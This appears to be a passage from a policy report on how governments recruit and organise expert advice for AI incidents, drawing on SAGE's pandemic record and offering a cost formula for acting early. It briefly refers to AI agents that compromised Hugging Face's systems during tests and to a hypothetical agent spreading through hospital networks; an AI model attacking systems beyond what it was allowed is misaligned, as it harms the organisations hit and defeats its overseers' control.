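The team in the 72-hour review would have needed people who could read a developer's test results and notice what was missing. Few such people work for governments. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the US government was "playing catch-up". In an incident, officials may have to borrow experts within days, often from the industry they are investigating.

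### Four ways to bring in an expert

A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, after which the expert returns to their old job. A permanent hire joins the government's staff, while a reserve is a list of experts who have agreed in advance to help in an emergency. Some advisers work for the government part-time and keep an outside job. The table shows typical terms, though contracts vary.

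| | How soon they can start | Who pays | Whom they answer to | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Weeks if terms exist, otherwise months | The home employer, a research funder or the host department | A manager in the host department | Internal papers and discussions, subject to clearance |
| Permanent hire | Months | The government | The government | The most, subject to clearance |
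| Reserve on call | Hours or days | Often only their usual employer | Whoever runs the advisory group, for that task | Papers for that task |
| Adviser with an outside job | Days or weeks | The government, the outside employer or both | The minister or official who appointed them, and their employer | Whatever officials choose to share |

Permanent hiring is usually too slow for an incident. US federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post in 2023.

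Secondments into the UK government usually last between three months and two years, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia*. Nobody has a reliable count of them, but the research funder UKRI has supported 111 policy fellows in three cohorts since 2021. Evaluators interviewed people involved in the first scheme and found that officials trusted the academics enough to bring them problems, and that the academics felt able to challenge established ways of working. That trust takes time to build, which is a good reason to arrange secondments before an incident.

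People who spoke to the Institute also explained why secondments fail. Some teams changed staff too often or had nobody with time to manage the newcomer. Others gave no training in how the civil service works. These problems are more common in one-off placements, and a secondment arranged in the first week of an incident would probably be a one-off. AISI's parent department has had a central team for secondments since April 2023, so it could probably place an AI expert faster than a department starting from scratch.

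### How academics joined the pandemic response

*Embedded Social Science and the British Government COVID-19 Response* (Tasker and Irvine, 2022) describes how the UK government took on some early-career academics on secondment during the pandemic to connect social science research with policy. Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia brought epidemic modellers into government. Most British modellers stayed at their universities and advised through a committee, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling (SPI-M).

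SPI-M existed before the pandemic, so it could start quickly. SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. From SAGE's second meeting, later that month, the modelling group worked on an operational footing as SPI-M-O, according to the UK Government's *Chapter 5*. Large university teams moved staff to the new work at once, but smaller ones took longer, so few teams were available to check one another's results in the early weeks.

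A secretariat of civil servants connected the modellers with the officials who needed their work. Its staff had experience of both epidemiology and policy and could decide which requests deserved the modellers' time. Angela McLean, a government scientist who co-chaired the group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she sometimes warned her academic colleagues that a detail they found fascinating did not matter for the policy question.

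The academics' independence also limited what they knew about the government's plans. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley, the group's other chair, describes "a fence" between people inside and outside government that stopped information from passing freely. Modellers had to guess which policies ministers were considering. By January 2021, a year after the group began its emergency work, the relationship had developed enough for the modellers to concentrate on choices the government might actually make. An AI expert would have the same difficulty if officials asked whether a model was dangerous without saying whether they were considering a public warning or a shutdown.

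The work was also exhausting. In his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Rule 9 Request to Dr Sebastian Funk*, Funk (2023) counted 85 main meetings and more than 80 written contributions in about two years. Another member told the inquiry of 83 main meetings and over 70 others, an average of three meetings every two weeks. Requests often arrived by email with very short deadlines, including over weekends. Funk called this "essentially unpaid and unrewarded work" and said it reduced the scientific output of those who did it, many of them junior. The government later provided money to the worst-affected universities to cover duties such as teaching, according to the UK Government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*.

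In March 2023, 27 people from the modelling community held a workshop about their experience. *Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams had relied on one or two people for essential tasks and had been too busy to train new colleagues properly. Many participants described burnout. A year later the organisers asked what had changed, and 14 people replied. *Improving modelling for epidemic response* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common answer was that nothing had changed, although several people had noticed more posts shared between government and research. Both groups were small and self-selected, but their complaints match Funk's.

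The inquiry recommended standard terms for advisers, including payment when the work takes them away from their jobs. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) promises to revise the terms by 2027, with guidance on when to compensate employers, including private companies. The government is also updating SAGE's existing register of experts, but warns that it cannot rely on the register alone because no list could cover every emergency.

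### RAMP: 1,800 offers of help in a week

By late March 2020, the modellers needed more people. On 25 March Mike Cates, a Cambridge mathematician acting for the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences), asked Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre, EPCC, to help organise volunteers. The programme, Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), began within days. EPCC's survey drew about 1,800 responses between 28 March and 2 April, half of them from groups, according to its *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) initiative* (2020). The formal volunteer phase ended in July.

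RAMP had no budget. *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues, 2022), written by RAMP's organisers, estimates that volunteers gave existing modelling teams more than 15 person-years of skilled work. That is about 3,300 working days, or less than two days for each of the roughly 2,000 responses the organisers eventually counted. The average is crude because it leaves out volunteers who built new models or reviewed preprints. But it fits the organisers' statement that far more people volunteered than the existing teams could absorb.

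Volunteers did well on self-contained tasks. Software engineers rewrote and tested existing code, and experienced scientists from other fields checked the methods and statistics in preprints. One Scottish offshoot brought together about 150 people. *Visualization for epidemiological modelling* reports that more than 20 specialists from 11 universities and two companies joined after the offshoot asked for help with charts and maps in May 2020.

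Ackland and colleagues conclude that thousands of volunteers could be deployed within days in a future emergency, but they do not say how long a typical volunteer took to become useful. Funk, however, said that lending computing experts to modelling teams "did not work well in practice" because the newcomers knew too little epidemiology. He was describing his own experience and did not name RAMP. RAMP's organisers were assessing their own programme. Both accounts are plausible if volunteers were quick to help with code but slow to learn which results mattered.

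In an AI incident, volunteer engineers could build search tools or check numbers against the original logs. Interpreting an agent's transcripts would be harder. Even the specialist investigators from METR and Redwood misunderstood the term "PHASEONE" until their third visit to OpenAI.

### AISI's staff and pay

In June 2023, the British department responsible for AI had one full-time researcher working on frontier models, according to the first progress report of the taskforce that became AISI. The taskforce brought in Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as research director while it recruited others. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. Some of its most senior people had worked at AI developers, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist (OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026 (OpenAI).

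AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. About half of this was a special allowance on top of a civil service salary. Anthropic was advertising some US research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares. AISI cannot match that, but it can offer researchers early access to several companies' models and a chance to influence policy.

Losing one senior expert can leave more than one vacancy. Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and gave up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would continue as AISI's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government had not yet named a new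 adviser to the prime minister. Two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the government still had access to Leung's advice but needed other people to do the daily work.

### CAISSI's staff and independence

CAISSI, the American testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News published on 8 November. The report described the centre as "tiny" and said it had lost staff and stopped publishing its research.

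CAISSI also had no permanent leader. In April the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as director and dropped him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that the government was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. It is unclear whether this was why he was dropped. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been CAISSI's acting director.

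Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a story by The Information that three senior officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before that, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

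Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure continued US leadership.

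A direct line to the White House could save time in an incident, because a tester could brief the president's advisers without going through the Commerce Department. The end of publication is more worrying. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Without published results to compare with what officials say, few people would know if an official toned down an unwelcome finding.

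Any US agency that needs AI experts faces some of the same difficulties as CAISI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes these partly to slow hiring and uncompetitive pay. It proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" of experts who could serve without interrupting their private-sector careers. Such a reserve could respond quickly, but many of its members would still work for the companies the government might need to investigate.

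### When the expert has a stake in the developer

If the US government had wanted an engineer in July who already knew how OpenAI ran its agents, nearly everyone qualified would have been a current or recent OpenAI employee. Many of them probably owned shares. If a harsh finding would reduce the share price by 5%, an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 by giving honest advice. Ties to former colleagues and the prospect of returning to the company could also influence an expert who owned no shares.

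Disclosure is the quickest remedy for conflicts of interest. SAGE's members had to declare relevant interests, and the government published a register. Officials can then see which advice to check, but the experts still have those interests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took part in SAGE in a personal capacity, and a scientist from the drug company GSK joined the modelling group on the same basis. Experts acting in a personal capacity don't speak for their employers, but their employers still pay them.

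Recusal means an expert stays out of decisions in which they have an interest. In September 2020, newspapers reported that the UK's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, held about £600,000 of shares in GSK, where he used to work. GSK was helping to develop a vaccine that the government had agreed to buy. The government replied that Vallance had no role in commercial decisions about vaccines. Recusal worked there because other people could negotiate the contracts. In an AI incident, it might exclude the only available person who understands the system.

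US law is stricter about money. Federal officials commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Officials whose shares create a conflict can sell them instead, and may be able to defer the tax on their gains. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell within days.

A mixed team reduces dependence on any one expert. The developer's engineer could explain how the system works, while an academic and someone from another company check the explanation against the logs. This takes more people and time. The developer may also refuse to show its secrets to a competitor's employee, who has an interest in making the developer look bad.

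Cooling-off periods keep people away from matters involving a recent employer. US ethics rules generally do this for a year after someone leaves a company, although an agency can authorise an exception. An engineer who waited a year might know little about the models then in use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, and by November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rules that stop officials from joining a developer after they leave government discourage people who want to return to industry, and would make a secondment from a developer almost impossible.

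For the first days of an incident, the best compromise is probably to have the developer's engineers explain the facts and have people with no stake in the company recommend action. Officials would still depend on the engineers' honesty, so they should check a few of the answers independently.

### Security clearance

Some experts cannot start because they lack security clearance. The British government aims to finish the check for regular access to secret material in 25 working days, and the check for top-secret material in 95. In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the vetting agency had been missing these targets. If officials had requested top-secret clearance for an expert on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, and the agency had met its target, the expert could have started in early December. In the United States, top-secret clearance took about eight months on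 average in early 2025.

Some of the best candidates may not qualify for security clearance. In Britain, secret clearance usually requires five years' residence in the country and top-secret clearance ten, while US clearance normally requires citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States.

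Officials can avoid much of this delay by classifying less. An expert needs clearance to see intelligence about a foreign attacker, or the classified tests under Trump's executive order of June 2026, but not to read an agent's transcript. If officials keep transcripts separate from classified material, uncleared experts can start reading the transcripts immediately.

A government can also clear the members of its reserve before an incident and give them secure laptops and a place to work. It could ask developers to agree standard confidentiality terms at the same time, since a government clearance does not entitle anyone to see a company's records. This would cost money and take up vetting staff's time, even for experts the government never calls on.

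Temporary clearance can help when officials have not prepared. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of American bank executives one-day clearances so it could brief them on cyberattacks against their banks. An AI expert could get a similar briefing within days, but would need longer access to analyse classified evidence throughout an investigation.

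## Emergency advisory groups: turning evidence into advice

Once experts have the evidence, they still have to agree on what it means and explain it to a minister who may have an hour to decide. In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) does this. Its minutes from early 2020 are public, so outsiders can compare its advice with the government's actions almost day by day.

### How SAGE works

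SAGE is an ad hoc committee that meets when ministers need coordinated scientific advice in an emergency, and its membership depends on the subject. Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate it. COBR is the group of ministers and officials that runs the response to the most serious emergencies. If a risk is growing but COBR has not yet met, the government chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary" SAGE meeting.

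The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE, sometimes with the chief medical officer, and also appoints its members, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. For a known risk, the department in charge should already have a list of experts. For an unexpected one, SAGE's secretariat has to find them. The guidance is to choose the most appropriate experts, who may not be the easiest to reach, and to avoid relying too much on a few people.

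A question from ministers goes through four stages:

1. Officials in COBR explain what ministers need to decide, and the secretariat, made up of civil servants, plans SAGE's work around it.
2. Sub-groups of specialists do the detailed work. In the pandemic, one of them was the modelling group SPI-M.
3. SAGE reviews their papers and agrees on its advice. It should state whether all, most, some or few of the experts agree, why the others disagree, and how uncertain the conclusion is.
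4. The secretariat writes a brief, and one representative, usually the chief scientific adviser, explains it to ministers.

The last stage depends heavily on one person, who has to present the full range of SAGE's views, including those from specialities other than their own. If the representative leaves out a disagreement, ministers may never learn of it.

SAGE also covers only part of what ministers need to know. The Treasury is responsible for economic advice, and intelligence reaches COBR separately. COBR's policy team is supposed to combine all of this into a set of options.

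### Its record before 2020

The government first used SAGE during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Before then, ministers got advice from specialist committees or directly from the chief scientific adviser and chief medical officer. The Institute for Government counts at least ten activations of SAGE between 2009 and the coronavirus outbreak.

The swine flu pandemic showed how easily people can misread a worst case. In July 2009 the government published a planning figure of up to 65,000 deaths in the UK. By the following March, 457 people had died. The figure was meant to help hospitals prepare, but many newspapers treated it as a forecast.

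The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 is closer to an AI incident, because a private company in another country held the best data. British officials needed to know whether British citizens in Tokyo were in danger. Four days after the earthquake, the chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, told those citizens through the embassy that even a reasonable worst case would not threaten the health of people in the city. The advisers could work out the largest plausible release of radiation, and how far the wind might carry it, without the company's full records. The Foreign Office still suggested that people consider leaving Tokyo, partly because of possible disruption to transport and supplies.

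SAGE also met after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The government has kept those minutes secret for reasons of national security.

### The change of strategy in March 2020

Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, used SAGE's minutes and papers to trace how its advice on COVID-19 changed. The table adds the government's main decisions.

| Date in 2020 | Evidence and advice | Government action |
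|---|---|---|
| 22 January | SAGE holds its first, precautionary meeting | |
| 27 February | SAGE discusses a paper on possible measures and leaves a central choice to politicians | |
| 2 March | Modellers report that the virus is very likely spreading within the UK | |
| 5 March | SAGE supports isolating people with symptoms and their households, and vulnerable people about two weeks later | |
| 10 March | SAGE discusses a paper that calls using only some of the available measures "ideal" | |
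| 12 March | | Asks people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| 13 March | SAGE learns that its data is five to seven days old and that the epidemic is further advanced than it thought | |
| 16 March | SAGE discusses new models and supports more social distancing as soon as possible | Asks whole households to isolate and everyone to avoid non-essential contact |
| 18 March | SAGE supports closing schools | Announces that schools will close |
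| 23 March | | Announces a national lockdown |

Until mid-March, SAGE favoured slowing the epidemic without stopping it. Its members feared that completely suppressing the virus in spring would lead to a larger wave in autumn, when hospitals are busier. Birch points out that this reasoning depended on the pessimistic assumptions that no vaccine would arrive soon and that people would change their behaviour only briefly.

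On 16 March SAGE considered a paper by a team at Imperial College London that compared this strategy with the strictest possible suppression. The team estimated that about 250,000 people in Great Britain could die under the milder strategy, and that demand for intensive care would far exceed the number of beds. Suppression could lead to far fewer deaths. The team had only just reached this conclusion, after revising its estimates of how many patients would need intensive care.

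Old data made the delay much more harmful. Later modelling cited by Birch put total infections in England at 20,000–28,000 by 2 March and 1.9–2.3 million by 23 March, which means they doubled about every three to three and a half days. On 16 March SAGE still thought cases were doubling every five to six days. At the faster rate, data five to seven days old misses roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all infections. Infections would have grown about tenfold in the 11 days between SAGE's advice of 5 March and that of 16 March.

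The government acted on some of SAGE's advice the same day. It asked people to avoid non-essential contact when SAGE supported more distancing, and announced school closures when SAGE supported them. It took seven to eleven days to act on the advice of 5 March, but SAGE had suggested starting those measures within one to two weeks. Most of the time lost up to 16 March therefore came from late data and a mistaken strategy, so faster briefings for ministers would not have recovered much of it.

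By the following week, ministers knew the danger but still relied mainly on voluntary measures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July.

SAGE's minutes show what it advised more clearly than why ministers acted. COBR's minutes are secret, and Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, has said that ministers often made the real decisions in informal meetings in Downing Street.

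### Criticisms of SAGE

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined SAGE as part of its investigation into how the UK's four governments made decisions. It heard 166 witnesses in person, according to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. In its November 2025 report, the inquiry judged that the governments had done "too little, too late". It found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but criticised how governments sought and used that advice.

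Ministers did not tell SAGE clearly what they were trying to achieve. SAGE could not identify the best measures without knowing whether ministers most wanted to save lives, keep hospitals open or limit damage to the economy. But ministers could not choose a sensible goal until they knew what was achievable. The Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre handled this problem by meeting at least three times with the people who asked a question. SAGE and ministers could have done something similar within a day or two, but somebody would have had to arrange it.

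Medical scientists and modellers dominated SAGE's early meetings. The inquiry recommended recruiting experts openly and including representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start. A larger group would bring in more kinds of knowledge but would find it harder to hold a proper discussion. SAGE deals with this by putting most specialists in sub-groups, but they then depend on someone else to present their views at the main meeting.

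The largest gap was in economic analysis, which more scientists would not have filled. The inquiry found little evidence that ministers in any of the four nations received substantial economic modelling, according to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a blog post that reproduces part of the report. Ministers had detailed estimates of how many deaths a measure might prevent, but much less information about its economic cost.

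SAGE's guidance at the time advised publishing minutes after an emergency had ended. The government also withheld members' names to protect them from lobbying and threats. In April 2020, *The Guardian* revealed that Cummings had attended meetings, and people began to question whether the advice was independent. The government published a list of participants on 4 May and the first minutes later that month, four months after the first meeting.

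Also on 4 May, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, held the first meeting of Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who broadcast their discussions online, so anyone could hear and challenge their reasoning. But they also campaigned for particular policies, including trying to eliminate the virus from the UK, and the group's name made it easy to confuse with the official SAGE.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends that governments publish scientific, economic and social advice, along with expert groups' minutes, at the earliest opportunity unless there is a good reason not to. The Cabinet Office has replied that the government "broadly agrees" with the inquiry's recommendations.

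Ministers often explained their decisions by saying they were "following the science". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this phrase gave the misleading impression that SAGE alone was deciding policy, and that this may have contributed to the abuse and threats some experts received. A submission to the inquiry that defended SAGE also called the phrase unhelpful. It argued that many of SAGE's critics had misunderstood its role, which is to advise elected politicians, who weigh the competing considerations. This is a fair defence of how SAGE should work, but in March 2020 SAGE also recommended particular measures.

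**Guessing what politicians would accept.** Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, later told *The Times* that scientists had thought a lockdown like China's would be impossible in Europe until Italy imposed one. Advisers have to consider whether people will obey a rule. But if they drop an option because they expect ministers to refuse it, ministers never get the chance to decide. It would be safer to include the option and note separately how difficult it might be.

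### Should advisers recommend an option?

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which explains what each option would probably achieve and leaves the choice to ministers, from "normatively heavy" advice, which endorses an option. Suppose an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers, and the company that runs it also supplies some hospitals' booking systems.

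| Kind of advice | What the minister might hear |
|---|---|
| Normatively light | "If you make the company shut down its model today, the attack will probably stop, but 40 hospitals will lose their booking systems. If you wait three days for the logs, we will know whether the shutdown is necessary, but the agent may spread further." |
| Normatively heavy | "Make the company shut down its model today." |

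An adviser who gives the second answer has decided that stopping the attack is worth the disruption to patients. The first answer also involves some value judgements, such as which options to mention, but it leaves the main one to the minister.

Birch thinks advisers should normally give light advice, because voters can hold ministers responsible for their choices but cannot remove scientists. He notes that light advice is difficult for the many decisions that are "mixed judgements", which depend on both facts and values. In February 2020, SAGE's paper described the choice of whether to start with strict or mild measures as "a political decision". It was partly political, but ministers also needed an epidemiologist to tell them which approach would work better.

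Birch argues that advisers may recommend an option in a grave emergency, when a significant fraction of a country's people are in immediate danger and there is no adequate plan. A minister may not then have time to question the advisers about every option. Values also matter less when one option is so much better that almost anyone would choose it.

SAGE's record gives mixed support for this argument. By 5 March, its advice had become more directive. It wrote that "the science supports" a particular set of measures, and four days later its paper described a milder package as ideal. Recommending the milder package was a mistake, and it probably made stricter measures look less reasonable to ministers for another week. On 16 March SAGE endorsed tougher measures and the government acted the same day, so a recommendation can speed up a decision, whether or not the advice is right.

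Birch argues that SAGE's main mistake was to rely too heavily on particular worst-case assumptions, and that endorsing a strategy was not in itself wrong. This is convincing but incomplete. The first British patient outside a trial received a vaccine in December 2020, much sooner than SAGE had assumed. But ministers could have seen the weakness more easily if the advice had read: "We prefer the milder package if no vaccine arrives within a year. If one might, stricter measures now could save many lives." Advisers who recommend an option should therefore also tell ministers which assumptions, if wrong, would change the recommendation.

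The July attack on Hugging Face would not have met Birch's condition, because it injured nobody. Advisers should have set out the options, such as stopping the tests or waiting for an outside investigation, and left the choice to ministers. An AI attack that disabled hospitals and cut off electricity across the country might well meet the condition, particularly if the government had no plan for it.

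Somebody would still have to decide whether the emergency was serious enough, probably before the evidence was complete. If the advisers decided this themselves, they would be giving themselves permission to recommend a policy. A simple solution is for the minister to ask them, "What would you do?" The secretariat could then record their recommendation separately from the options. The minister would get a direct answer and clearly remain responsible for the decision.

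### Could SAGE handle an AI incident?

SAGE's procedures are flexible enough to cover AI, and the precautionary meeting would be particularly useful. The chief scientific adviser could have called one on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, without waiting for anyone to be harmed in Britain. If several departments could claim to lead the response, the Cabinet Office would advise the prime minister on which to choose and coordinate the response until one was chosen. But SAGE would face three difficulties that were less serious in the pandemic.

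The shortage of independent experts affects advisory groups as much as secondments. Even former government advisers may have ties to a developer. In the September letter from the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

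The second difficulty is secret data. SAGE's guidance has a procedure for handling intelligence, and it could be adapted. Members with the highest security clearance see the intelligence first and agree with the intelligence team on what they can pass to the other members, who then base their advice on that material. In an AI incident, two or three members could read the agents' transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and tell the rest of the group what happened.

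However, intelligence agencies work for the government, while a developer can refuse to share its records. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The members who had seen the transcripts would also be hard to challenge, because their colleagues could not check what they had left out.

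The third is speed. SAGE met 21 times between 22 January and the end of March 2020, or about twice a week. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems over three days, so a similar attack could begin and end between two meetings. The guidance acknowledges that it is hard to assemble eminent experts quickly. SAGE could still help ministers decide what to do in the weeks after an attack, but someone else would have to advise them in the first hours.

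If an unknown chemical, biological or radiological substance might have contaminated the public, the UK Health Security Agency immediately coordinates scientific advice until SAGE or a local advisory group is ready. AISI could do the same for AI incidents, since it has technical staff and access to many of the models. Another body would need to take this role for incidents in AISI's own tests, such as the one in late July.

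### Who advises governments on AI now

Several newer bodies already advise on AI or make decisions about it. The table compares them with SAGE.

| Body | Independence | Speed | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Government and outside experts, whom the chief scientific adviser appoints | Needs time to assemble | Publishes minutes and papers, with exceptions for security and policy advice |
| AISI | Government staff who rely on developers' cooperation | Can start at once on models it already has | Publishes many test results |
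| UK AI Taskforce and AI Cabinet committee | Part of the government | Ministers and staff are already in place | Cabinet committees' discussions are normally secret |
| EU scientific panel | Experts who must be independent of AI providers | Can raise an alert without being asked, but the Commission decides what to do | Members' interests are public, but the AI Act does not require it to publish alerts |
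| US AI task force | Answers to the White House | Has a direct route to the president | The White House announces some decisions but has kept its framework for testing models secret |

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. AISI wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The letter's main conclusion was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. AISI believed it but remained "highly uncertain", as quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

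The government published the letter that afternoon at Burnham's request, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). This was much faster than the release of SAGE's first minutes in 2020. But a prime minister who disliked AISI's conclusions might not make the same request.

The conclusion Burnham read out is rather vague by SAGE's standards because it gives no probability range. A minister deciding how much to spend on safeguards would also want to know how many of AISI's researchers agreed and which new evidence would most reduce their doubts.

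The day before the letter, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do, and both men had a commercial interest in the second answer.

Burnham announced the AI Taskforce on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, led SAGE through the pandemic and reports directly to the prime minister. But the Taskforce has a different job from SAGE. It directs and carries out the government's AI strategy, including the use of AI in public services and economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its responsibility for promoting AI could conflict with its advice in an emergency, when it might have to tell ministers to switch some AI systems off.

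The same announcement moved responsibility for AISI to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The move should shorten the route from AISI's researchers to the prime minister. It also puts them closer to politicians who have promised that AI will bring growth, so publishing their findings regularly becomes more important.

On 30 November Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its members will be ministers who make decisions, so it will need advice from elsewhere. It may face problems like the attack that took services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline that month. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had helped. He ordered an investigation, an expert-led review at the department and a review of cyber defences across government. The statement announcing these measures did not mention SAGE.

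Ministers may be unable to act on the advice, whoever gives it. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed access to models and the "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's AI rules.

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to come under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate the model, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

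Unlike SAGE, the panel does not have to wait for politicians to ask a question. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, which partly addresses the problem of secret data. But an alert in July would have come too early for the Commission to enforce those requests. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the panel has ever issued an alert, since neither it nor the Commission has to announce one.

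President Trump's AI task force set the December deadline for companies to hire outside auditors. Auditors could improve the evidence that companies hold before an incident, but somebody would still have to interpret it for the president. CAISSI officials, some of whom were reportedly moving to the White House, might do this.

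## Acting before the evidence is complete

Even the best advisers may have to tell a minister that the facts will take another two weeks to establish. The minister must then either act on weak evidence or let possible harm continue. A simple calculation helps with that choice and shows why officials should prepare a first measure that they can easily undo.

### When waiting is worth its cost

The choice depends on four quantities:

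- **p**, the probability that the incident is serious
- **h**, the harm it does each day if it is serious
- **d**, the number of days until officials know the facts
- **c**, the cost of acting if the incident turns out not to be serious

If the minister waits and the incident is serious, the delay costs h × d. If the minister acts now and it is not serious, the action wastes c. After weighting each cost by its probability, acting now is better when:

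p × h × d > (1 − p) × c

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI agent that broke into the hospital group's booking system is also attacking other hospitals and doing £50 million of harm a day. Each day of waiting then costs an average of £5 million. Shutting down the model across the country has a 90% chance of being needless and wasting £100 million, so the average waste is £90 million. Waiting costs that much after 18 days, so the shutdown is worth it only if the facts are more than 18 days away. In the example the advice arrived on day 13, so the minister should wait.

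Suppose the developer could instead block the model from hospital networks, and restore access within hours if the alarm was false. If this stopped the harm just as well but a false alarm wasted only £10 million, acting now would be better than waiting whenever the evidence would take more than 1.8 days to arrive. The minister should act immediately.

The table shows the shortest wait for the facts, in days, that makes acting now the better choice, assuming serious harm costs £50 million a day.

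| Cost of acting needlessly | 1% chance it is serious | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 198 days | 18 days | 2 days |
| £10 million | 19.8 days | 1.8 days | 0.2 days |

In the first days, nobody may be able to estimate p with any confidence, but officials can calculate how likely the incident would have to be to justify each measure. If the facts are expected in 13 days, the shutdown is justified at a probability above about 13%, and the network block above only 1.5%. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 30% can still agree on the block. This matters because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed can prevent governments from acting together.

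### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the action stops all the harm at once, that the harm is the same every day, that the loss from a needless action is fixed, and that waiting reveals the truth. Some of these assumptions will not hold in real incidents.

**The action may only partly work.** If it stops half the harm, the waiting times in the example double, from 18 to 36 days for the shutdown and from 1.8 to 3.6 days for the block.

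**The harm may grow.** If the harm stayed at £1 million a day, the shutdown would make sense only if the facts would take more than 900 days to establish. If the harm started at £1 million on the first day and doubled every day, the shutdown would make sense even if the facts would take only ten days. An agent that copies itself or spreads between networks could cause this kind of growth, so a small loss on the first day is not a good reason to wait.

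**The cost may build up daily.** If officials lift a restriction as soon as they know the facts, its total cost depends on how long the investigation takes. The length of the investigation then affects both sides of the formula equally and drops out. In the example, a restriction that costs less than about £5.6 million a day is worth imposing however long the investigation takes. This holds only if officials do lift the restriction, which is a good reason to give every emergency restriction an expiry date.

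**Waiting may not reveal the truth.** OpenAI's first explanation of the July attack stood for 36 days before METR and Redwood contradicted it. Delay may do harm and still leave a minister with a wrong answer, so waiting is worth less than the formula suggests.

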